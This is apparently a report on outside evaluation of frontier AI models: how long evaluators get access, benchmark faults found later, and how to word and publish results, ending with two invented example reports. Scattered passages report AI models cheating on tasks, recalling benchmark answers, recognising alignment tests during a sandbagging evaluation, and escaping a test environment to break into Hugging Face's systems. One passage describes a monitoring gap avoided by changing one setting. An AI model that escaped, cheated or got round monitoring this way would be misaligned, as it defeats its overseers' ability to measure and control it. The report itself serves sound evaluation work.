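The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, says that giving outside evaluators at least 20 business days is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations says that at least 20 business days are often necessary for substantially new systems. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU figure in one passage as a requirement, but the Code's phrase "appropriate for most" allows exceptions.

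The table compares published windows with that figure. The entries for OpenAI's models come from miclchen. Weekdays were counted or estimated from the published dates and durations, and include any public holidays.

| Model | Evaluator | Published time | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | about 5 |
| GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks | 17 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks | 9 |
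| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | about 5 |

None of these tests is known to have lasted 20 weekdays. METR's test of GPT-5 came closest, with 17 weekdays between METR's first access and its preliminary results. The total would be exactly 20 if METR kept its access until the day before the release, but it is unclear from the public record whether it did. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had to divide its eight days between two checkpoints of GPT-5.5.

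According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have one to three weeks with a model can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can use existing benchmarks, basic prompts and familiar attacks, but they usually lack the time to design new tests, build a special scaffold or repeat tests that failed. With longer access, they can do all of this and collect more runs. Most of the evidence for this is evaluators' own experience. A more direct test would be to give the same group a model for one week, record the group's conclusions, and see how many changed after four weeks.

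Evaluations take time even with fast computing. If a team needs two days to change a scaffold, run it and study the results, it can complete one such cycle in three days and ten in 20 days. More staff can investigate several problems at once, but they still have to wait for each result before they can learn from it.

Twenty days may still be too few. If the GPT-4 tester who spoke to the Financial Times was right, a four-week test would have missed abilities that appeared only after two months. Testing a minor update with an existing set of tasks may take much less time. The right length depends on how new the model is and how much of the test is ready, so a single figure can serve as a default but doesn't guarantee quality.

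A longer window also has drawbacks. The developer has to support and supervise the testers for longer, and may have to delay the release. Charnock and colleagues add that the model can change so much during 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. The delay is a serious objection when models hold the lead for a median of about seven weeks, since a four-week wait would use up more than half of that time. Both objections are weaker if testing overlaps with the final stages of training and the evaluator checks the finished model at the end.

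### Starting earlier, staying longer or delaying the release

Early access to a checkpoint similar to the final model addresses much of the objection about delay. While the developer is still training the model, the evaluator can adapt its tools, find broken tasks and learn how the model tends to fail. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer can provide checkpoints through an ordinary API at relatively low cost, without delaying the release. The evaluator then spends the last few days repeating the most important tests on the final version.

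OpenAI has moved towards this arrangement. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced on 22 September that outside groups could assess its models during training, and that it was in talks with METR and Redwood Research. The announcement named no partner and set no terms of access. Ten days earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings.

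Altman promised embedded assessment as well as early checkpoints. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a company with access similar to that of its own staff. They can examine how the company uses a model internally, which is hard to examine through an API. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and changing one setting removed the label and avoided the monitoring. METR also found that the system was not monitoring subagents, the helpers to which an agent delegates work.

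These were important findings for three weeks' work by one person, and METR thought some would have been very hard to reach without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. But the findings concern the company's safeguards and do not show what its models can do. Embedded staff would still need realistic scenarios and good elicitation to answer the questions Apollo could not answer.

A second assessment shows that it is hard to set the length in advance. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had planned for two days on site but agreed to extend the work to six so that the investigators could resolve questions and address weaknesses in their draft report. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine,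 but could not query the model involved. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run.

Charnock and colleagues compare three ways to set the length:

- A fixed period is easy to plan, but it may end just as an unexpected problem appears.
- A flexible period continues until the evaluators have completed agreed tests or reached an agreed level of confidence. An upper limit can stop it from running on indefinitely.
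- A continuous assessment has no planned end and lets evaluators follow changes as they happen.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, because companies change their models and internal systems so quickly that a report can soon be out of date. But continuous assessment takes the most staff, and evaluators who spend years inside a company may become less independent of it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators have peers who work elsewhere review their findings periodically, and that they avoid significant commercial ties with the developer.

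Anthropic's first large arrangement shows that this last condition may be hard to meet. According to Constantin, the company said in September 2026 that it would embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture and pay the firm at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code. Anthropic said the money should come from a shared fund or from governments, but that neither source exists yet. Continuous access would give these evaluators far more time than AISI or Apollo had, but readers could reasonably question how freely the evaluators might criticise a company that is both a major client and a supplier of their firm.

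With a minimum waiting period, the developer would instead hand over the final model and wait a set number of days before releasing it. This would protect the evaluator from last-minute schedule cuts and ensure that the version tested is the one the public will use. It would also delay every release, including those that turn out to be harmless, and the wait could become a formality if nobody has to act on what the testers find.

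The wait could be fairly short if evaluators had already spent several weeks with similar checkpoints. Five working days would be enough to repeat the main tests, compare the results with those from the earlier version and read a sample of transcripts. That would not be enough time to investigate a new problem, so the agreement should specify in advance what would justify an extension. Apollo's experience suggests that if the evaluator cannot interpret its results because the model recognises the tests, the developer should either extend the window or release the model without claiming that the evaluation supports its safety.

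## What later checking did to published results

Spending more days on a model does not help if the fault is in the benchmark or the analysis, and evaluators often reuse both from one model to the next without rechecking them. In 2026 several organisations rechecked their own results, or benchmarks they had built or recommended, and found faults that had lasted from days to more than a year.

| Result or benchmark | In use from | Fault reported | Time between | Size of the fault |
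|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | 3 March 2026 | 11 days | Estimate fell from about 14.5 to 12 hours |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months | At least 82 of 138 audited problems flawed |
| SWE-Bench Pro | February 2026, when OpenAI recommended it | July 2026 | 5 months | About 30% of 731 public tasks broken |
| FrontierMath | February 2025, for most of the problems | June 2026 | 15 months | Errors in 147 of 350 problems |

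### A penalty that flattened the curve

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the program for fitting time-horizon curves had not been looking for the curve that matched a model's results best. It maximised

C × (fit to the results) − β²,

where *β* is the steepness of the curve and *C* was 10. The second term favoured curves that fell more gently than the results justified. METR has since raised *C* to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

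Suppose, for example, that one model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and another solves 20%, and both have a true steepness of 0.6. The stronger model's time horizon is then about 10 hours, and the weaker model's is about 6 minutes. If the penalty flattens both curves to 0.55 without changing the success rates at one hour, the stronger model's horizon rises to 12.4 hours and the weaker model's falls to 4.8 minutes. The models keep their order, but the stronger model's horizon is now about 155 times as long as the weaker one's instead of about 100 times.

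METR found the same pattern in its own results. The mistake tended to lower the estimated horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, and fixing it cut recent estimates by up to 20%. Blockchain News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New Benchmark* gave the first estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. The corrected figure was 11 hours 59 minutes, which is 17% lower but well inside the original interval.

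After finding one mistake, METR tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. Counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 to 9 hours, even though the change only added successes. The horizon fell because the model's few failures on very easy tasks had been flattening its curve. Fitting other types of curve lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

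Task lengths are uncertain too. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and the other lengths were estimates. METR calculates that correcting for this kind of error could reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but it has little confidence in the figure. It considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions about the analysis.

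### Tests that reject correct repairs

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified to remove bad tasks from an older benchmark. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second review, which covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

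That percentage applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that models often failed, and faulty tests can cause such failures. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362, some of which may have tests that accept wrong answers.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task description did not specify. One task asks for an improvement to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description did not include. One of these tasks came from a code change that fixed three problems, but its description covers only one.

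OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced specific details of some tasks or their solutions. This is good evidence that they had been exposed to those tasks, but it does not show how many points the exposure added to each model's score.

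OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 of them broken. In a separate review, with five engineers checking each task, the engineers judged 249 broken. The estimate that about 30% are broken is a share of all the public tasks, and it would be higher if it included broken tasks that the filter missed.

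The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but by the agents' count only 531 were sound, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. The engineers considered tests that accept incomplete repairs to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, which is too few to account for all 105. A model might pass the others by guessing what the tests check for, remembering the answer or finding it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

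### Errors in the answer key

Expert mathematicians write and vet FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumes an error rate of 10% to be cautious. It concludes that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human checking, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share with errors at 42%, about four times the cautious assumption. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Some problems that had seemed too hard for the models may have had the wrong answer on file.

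Backlist's digest of Epoch's announcements, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, reports that scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar.

### When the order of the models survives

The FrontierMath result supports a common defence of flawed benchmarks. A broken task is broken for every model, the argument goes, so the scores may be wrong but the ranking is right. To see when this works, suppose a share *q* of the tasks is faulty. Model A passes a share *a* of the sound tasks and a share *f* of the faulty ones, and Model B has its own values. The published gap is

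gap = (1 − q)(a_A − a_B) + q(f_A − f_B).

The defence holds if the second term is zero, meaning both models pass the same share of the faulty tasks. In the invented example below, 30 of 100 tasks have tests that no one could pass without inside knowledge.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sound tasks passed, out of 70 | 56 | 49 |
| Total if neither model has seen the faulty tasks | 56 | 49 |
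| Total if Model B remembers the answers to 12 faulty tasks | 56 | 61 |

Model A passes 80% of the sound tasks and Model B passes 70%. In the first case, the faults lower both scores and shrink the gap from 10 points to 7, but Model A still leads. In the second, Model B scores higher in the published comparison although it is worse at the sound tasks. Model B would also come out ahead if it had found a way to trick the scorer on those 12 tasks.

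A much smaller difference can change the order when models' scores are close. Amin (2026) found in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* that the top five scores on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of each other. A lead of 1.3 points on the 418 problems outside OpenAI's list of 82 is between five and six problems, so a rival that passed six more of the flawed problems on that list would overtake the leader. GPT-5.2's 31 unlikely successes are more than enough to do this, although other models may have passed many of the same tasks.

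Faulty problems can also lower the scores of models able to solve them while leaving other scores unchanged, even when no model has cheated or seen the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a correction to two problems in January 2026. The first had a grading error, and regrading the saved answers gave credit to five entries, all versions of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5 Pro. The second had an error in the problem statement. Epoch gave the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10%, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort solved it. Each of the roughly 50 problems in the set is worth about two points, so these two entries gained about four points and most others gained nothing.

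METR saw a similar imbalance when it left out the public tasks in its suite. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects that a handful of tasks happened to suit this model. Exposure to the public tasks could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks responsible for most of the difference. Cheating can have an even larger effect, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

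The defence is therefore reasonable for models that are far apart and for rankings as a whole, but weak for two models ranked next to each other at the top, which buyers and developers most want to compare.

### One claim in seven

Some conclusions fail even when the tasks are sound. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) audited a ranking of eight open models from the same study. Each model had listed the rules and conditions in a set of prompts, several times per prompt. The ranking was based on how closely a model's lists agreed from one run to the next, with 1 for identical lists, and the models' average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.96.

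Sarkar examined seven claims and assumptions. Only the claim that gpt-oss:120b was the least consistent model remained strongly supported. That model came last in 99% of random resamples of the prompts. The top-ranked model stayed first in only 68%, and its score was based on three prompts, compared with 22 for the runner-up.

Other claims depended on choices that Sarkar had not recorded at the time. Some models had run the same prompt in more than one round of testing, and an analyst could reasonably keep either the round with the larger budget or the earliest one. Switching rules changed four of the eight rows in the ranking and lowered the share of cases with identical lists in every run from 27.6% to 20.5%.

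An earlier version of the study had called DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models inaccessible. A more likely explanation is that Sarkar's program stopped waiting for an answer after 60 seconds, and these models often reason at length before answering. Sarkar withdrew the claim but could not confirm the cause because the provider had retired the models. Four of the eight ranked models were also unavailable within ten weeks of the measurements.

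Because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and could reanalyse them, the audit needed new runs only to check which models were still available and to test the effect of output limits. The study covers one specialised task and few prompts, so one in seven is not an estimate of how many published claims would survive such an audit.

### One source for many results

A fault in one evaluation programme can affect every conclusion that uses its data. Costa assembled a record of 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 to see whether it could support forecasts of AI progress. Of its 71 quantitative results, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. A mistake like the one in METR's curve fitting could shift nearly three quarters of these results, and comparing the METR results with each other would not reveal it.

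Different kinds of evidence also rarely cover the same systems. Only seven systems have both a METR horizon and a public estimate of the computing power used to train them. Another comparison uses seven systems to link two versions of METR's task suite. A doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one, so a forecaster who joins the two series may mistake a change of test for faster progress. With seven systems the conversion is imprecise, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a simple shift would take about 31 systems. Costa chose the systems for this purpose, so the percentages do not describe AI evaluation in general.

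### What more time would have caught

METR and Sarkar could have found their analysis mistakes soon after the runs finished, because the data they needed already existed. Refitting METR's curve without the penalty, for example, requires no further access to the model. But evaluators have little time left for such checks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the roughly 1,000 runs for one model should take about a day, but broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and reviews of suspected cheating stretch the whole process to at least one to two weeks. An extra day for analysis could be more useful than an extra day of runs.

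With a longer window, the coding team would have caught only some of the faulty tasks. It could read every task that all four of its models failed in all five runs, and would probably find a few bad tests. It could not repeat OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, in which five engineers reviewed each of 286 tasks. At an hour per review, those 1,430 reviews would take one person about 36 working weeks. Careful review in advance is not enough either, since three engineers had approved every problem in SWE-bench Verified.

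Some of the evidence did not exist when the benchmarks came out. OpenAI identified the suspicious problems from a strong model's failures, and AI-assisted review found the errors in FrontierMath. OpenAI says that such faults are easier to detect now than they were even a short time ago. Contamination also takes time, because models can learn the answers only after someone has published them.

Independent checks of developers' scores arrive weeks to months after a release, according to Amin. By then, correcting a result may depend on what the evaluator saved. In January, Epoch corrected the scores for one of its two faulty problems by regrading saved answers, but it had to run the models again for the other.

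## How to report a short evaluation

Readers rarely have the saved answers that let Sarkar and Epoch AI correct their results, so they depend on the report. In 2025 OpenAI drew criticism for not running certain safety tests on the final version of its o1 model. According to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and ‘illicit advice'*, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company had tested near-final versions and that the later changes were too small to require new tests. He acknowledged that OpenAI had missed an opportunity to explain the difference more clearly, which it could have done with one sentence naming the tested checkpoint.

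### What a reader needs to know

| What to report | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model identifier and host | An alias may point to another model next week, and two hosts can run the same weights differently |
| First and last date of data collection | The reader can compare the dates with later news of updates, faults and corrections |
| Settings and token limits | Reasoning effort or budget alone can move a score by more than the gap between two models |
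| Scaffold, harness version and task version | Another team needs the same software to repeat the test |
| Number of questions and number of repeats | Repeats are no substitute for new questions |
| Exclusions and reruns | A selective rule can raise the score |
| Canary results | They may reveal a change in the service during the test |
| Hours of elicitation for each model | A failure after two hours of tuning is weaker evidence than a failure after two weeks |
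| Conflicts of interest | Payments or free access may influence what the evaluator tests and concludes |
| The developer's right to review | The reader can judge whether the developer could have removed anything |
| Work planned but not done | Readers may otherwise assume that the evaluator looked and found nothing |

Most of these items take a line each, but a single model identifier is not enough if the results come from several snapshots. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes the tested model as the final released snapshot. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Each figure in such a report needs a label identifying the snapshot it came from.

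The token limit affects both a model's score and what that score means. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of simulated cyber attacks in which AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success where a user could keep trying. If each attempt costs $40 and 5% of attempts succeed, a success costs $800 on average, which a well-funded attacker might consider cheap.

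The report should also explain how the evaluator checked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers and faulty tasks, and how confirmed cases affected the score. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.4, whose time horizon METR first estimated at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers found that the model had cheated in some of its successful attempts. Readers need both figures and the rule METR used to score those attempts in each.

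A reassuring result can look stronger than it is if the report leaves out signs that the model recognised the test. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when high scores might block its release or lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples.

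### Who paid and who could object

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. They recommend making disclosure of financial relationships mandatory and giving the developer a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions.

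Each report should state the confidentiality and publication terms that applied to its own test, even though OpenAI has described its general terms for outside testers. The terms for a particular test can be quite specific, as in the embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo's four-month assessment. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has its own independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

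Limits on access matter as much as limits on publication. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. Both sides' accounts suggest the report should list what the assessors asked to see and did not get.

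An evaluator who uses only the public service may face restrictions too. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere does so explicitly, while the other five have broader clauses about competing products that could cover benchmarking. If the evaluator needed permission, the report should mention this and any conditions.

### What the published guidance asks for

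The published guidance covers different parts of a report, so an evaluator will probably need more than one document.

NIST's draft AI 800-2, open for comment until 31 March 2026, sets out voluntary practices for running automated benchmarks on language models, with aims that include validity, transparency and reproducibility. AI 800-3 covers statistical uncertainty. A report that follows it should state whether its interval describes accuracy on the fixed benchmark or on the wider population of questions. The statistical models in AI 800-3 can also estimate how much each source of variation affects a score, which NIST considers useful context.

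NAAIMES (2026), the best-practice document of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, does not cover how to interpret results. It also does not cover agents, although many of its practices apply to them, and refers evaluators to NIST's draft and other documents.

STREAM proposes a standard way to report capability evaluations of frontier models. Abraham and Bucknall mention it alongside Audit Cards, a proposed structured format for reporting an evaluation's context and methods.

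OpenAI's playbook focuses on agents and safeguards. It asks evaluators to state which of three claims they are testing: that a model can do something with strong elicitation, that one model outperforms another under the same conditions, or that safeguards withstand an attack. It leaves open how to evaluate a model's propensity to misbehave. For comparisons between models, it suggests OpenAI's open-source program Codex as a possible shared scaffold. Evaluators who use Codex for this should disclose it in their report, because a company's tools may work best with its own models.

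OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September 2026, are more general. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that they define a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test. The claim should include the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists other principles, including an agreed scope, transparent methods, independent assessors and responsible publication.

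NIST's draft and both OpenAI documents favour transparency about methods, but the guidance on time is uneven. AEF-1, the standard for outside evaluations, includes the 20-business-day guideline mentioned earlier. Under OpenAI's September principles, assessments may last weeks or months, and the developer gets time to fix problems before the assessors publish. The playbook's list of details to disclose includes the clock time allowed for a task, but not the test dates or how long the evaluator had access. An evaluator could therefore disclose everything on that list without revealing that the whole test took three days. This report's checklist includes the two dates and the hours of elicitation to fill this gap.

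Abraham and Bucknall's survey is a partial check on what developers disclose in practice. It examines whether an outsider can connect a developer's published safety evaluation to the model its customers use, but does not measure how well system cards follow STREAM or AEF-1.

| Disclosure or permission | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---:|
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
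| Public benchmarking permitted by the terms of service | 3 |
| Pinned identifier for the evaluated model | 1, in part |
| A way to match the model in use to its evaluation | 0 |

The developers earned an average of 44.4% of the available points across the survey. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points, and Meta scored lowest, with 8.

### Presenting the numbers

A report comparing two models should give the gap between them, its interval and the number of questions. The evalci software by Chandrahas prints these on one line, along with the p-value and the name of the test. The earlier paired example could be written as: "On the same 200 tasks, with one run per task, Model A's success rate was 5 percentage points higher than Model B's (95% interval from 1.8 points lower to 11.8 points higher)."

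Separate error bars for the two scores are a poor substitute because they ignore the pairing. They can also overlap even when the gap is statistically significant, so readers who compare them by eye may miss a real difference.

The evaluator should also report how many comparisons they made. When Chandrahas reanalysed a ranking of nine models, only the eight gaps between neighbours were of interest, but the correction for multiple comparisons covered all 36 pairs that the ranking implied. The original table did not show whether all the scores came from one harness or some came from the developers' own reports. Labelling the origin of every row would make this clear. Publishing a file with one line for each combination of question, model and repeat would also let readers redo the analysis.

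A strict ranking is misleading when the test cannot separate neighbouring models. The alternative is to put them in groups, but the groups may overlap. Suppose three models score 64%, 60% and 56%, and the test can separate only gaps larger than 6 points. It separates the first model from the third, but neither of them from the second. A common solution is to mark the models with letters:

| Model | Score | Group |
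|---|---:|---|
| First | 64% | a |
| Second | 60% | a, b |
| Third | 56% | b |

If two models share a letter, the test did not find a difference between them. The report should also state the smallest difference the test would usually detect. A customer who wanted a single winner can still use the result, for example by choosing the cheapest or fastest model in the top group.

Every table should give the dates of data collection and the name of the scaffold in its title or columns. People copy tables without the surrounding text, and an undated score may still circulate after the provider has replaced the model.

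### Wording the conclusions

A conclusion should cover no more than the evaluator tested. The table gives some invented examples.

| Too strong | Better |
|---|---|
| "Model A cannot carry out the attack." | "Model A did not complete the attack in ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, using the scaffold described." |
| "Model B does not sabotage research." | "The team observed no sabotage in 300 runs, ten in each of 30 scenarios. Model B often recognised the scenarios as tests." |
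| "Model C is the best at coding." | "Model C solved more of these 200 repair tasks than the other three models." |
| "The two models are equally good." | "The test found no clear difference. It would usually have found a gap of 8 points." |
| "A second test confirmed the result." | "The same team repeated the test with the same set-up a week later, and the scores differed by 2 points." |

One genuine success is enough to report that a model can do a task, but the report should include the number of attempts it took. No number of failures is enough to report that a model cannot do the task.

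Cautious wording can also be too vague to be useful. "Model A may have limited cyber capabilities" gives a reader less information than "no successes in ten attempts", although it sounds more careful. Exact numbers and conditions are better than extra qualifiers.

Decision-makers often need the evaluators' opinion as well as the results. Evaluators can give that opinion if they label it as a judgement and explain its basis. METR did this with GPT-5.6 Sol when it called its time-horizon figures unreliable and drew its conclusion from other evidence.

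### A preliminary note and a fuller report

A team can publish a dated preliminary note soon after the last run and a fuller report some weeks later. The note contains the comparisons named in the plan, the items in the checklist, any known faults, and the date of the next version. For the fuller report, the team reads more transcripts, checks the released snapshot if the first runs used an earlier one, and considers any factual corrections from the developers.

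The fuller report needs a change log that gives the date of each change, the old and new figures, the reason and the effect on the conclusions. METR's correction for Opus 4.6 could have read: "3 March 2026: We changed the time horizon from about 14.5 to 12 hours after correcting the curve fitting. The new figure lies within the original interval." The old version should remain available so that readers who cited it can see what has changed.

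The report should also explain what would make it out of date. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and that they should lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger:

- A large change in capability or refusals leads to a full re-evaluation.
- A measurable drift in the answers to fixed prompts leads to updated documentation.
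- A change to a component such as the system prompt, safety classifier or router leads to a public notice.

Abraham and Bucknall regard their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, but an evaluator can still use the list to decide when to mark a report as outdated.

A serious drawback of publishing in two stages is that people may remember the first number, and a correction may never reach everyone who read the original. The team can reduce this risk by putting the groups of models in the headline and the individual scores only in the table. A reader who remembers that three models were too close to separate does not need a correction if one of the scores later moves by 2 points. The title should include the word "preliminary" and the date, and the new version should appear at the same web address.

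Whether to publish an early note depends on what readers would do with it. If a model has helped testers with a dangerous task and its release is days away, waiting for a perfect estimate could do more harm than publishing a rough one. A report of a 1-point lead on a public ranking can wait. The developer's right to fix problems before publication may also delay a warning. That delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but before testing begins, the evaluator and developer should agree on a maximum delay.

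### A misleading report of five days' work

The coding team finishes its runs on Friday, 6 November 2026. In this invented example, it publishes the following headline and table:

> Model A is the world's best coding AI, and none of the leading models cheats

| Rank | Model | Score |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | Model A | 62.4% |
| 2 | Model B | 60.1% |
| 3 | Model C | 57.0% |
| 4 | Model D | 45.2% |

All four scores are correct. But the headline extends a result from 200 repair tasks to coding in general, and the ranks make it look as if the test separated the first three models. The statement about cheating is based on a program that checked only for changes to the test files. Nobody could repeat the evaluation, because the dates, model identifiers and settings are missing.

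### The same results in a sound half-page report

**Preliminary comparison of four models on 200 coding tasks, 2–6 November 2026. Version 1, published 7 November.**

Models A, B and C solved more of the tasks than Model D. The test did not separate A, B and C from one another.

| Model identifier | Average score | Lead over Model D (interval) | Group |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| model-a-2026-10-12 | 62.4% | 17.2 points (10.6 to 23.8) | a |
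| model-b-2026-10-20 | 60.1% | 14.9 points (8.3 to 21.5) | a |
| model-c-2026-09-30 | 57.0% | 11.8 points (5.2 to 18.4) | a |
| model-d-2026-10-27 | 45.2% | – | b |

The 95% intervals are corrected for comparing all six pairs of models. The largest gap within group a was 5.4 points (−1.2 to 12.0). With the same correction, the test would usually detect a true gap of about 9 points.

Each model attempted every task five times through its developer's own endpoint. All four used the same scaffold, high reasoning effort, the default temperature and at most two million tokens per run. The team spent four hours tuning the instructions for each model on separate practice tasks. The attached files give the harness and task versions and the result of every run.

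The team reran 61 attempts that had lost their connection, under a rule written in advance. Four tasks had faulty tests, and no model solved them. Excluding these tasks changes each gap by at most 0.4 points. The canary set raised one alarm, for Model C after the fourth round. In 250 check runs, Model C scored 1.2 points lower than on the same tasks before the alarm (95% interval from 8.2 points lower to 5.8 higher).

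Software found no changes to the test files in 1,000 runs of each model. If tampering depends only on the task, each model could still tamper on up to about 1.5% of similar tasks. The team did not check systematically for other kinds of cheating.

The developer of Model A provided free access and reviewed a draft for confidential information. It requested no changes. The team has no other financial ties to the four developers.

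The team planned to try a second scaffold and read 400 transcripts, but it read 250 and did not try the scaffold. Version 2, due on 27 November, will cover the remaining work and list any corrections. The results apply only to the model versions identified in the table.
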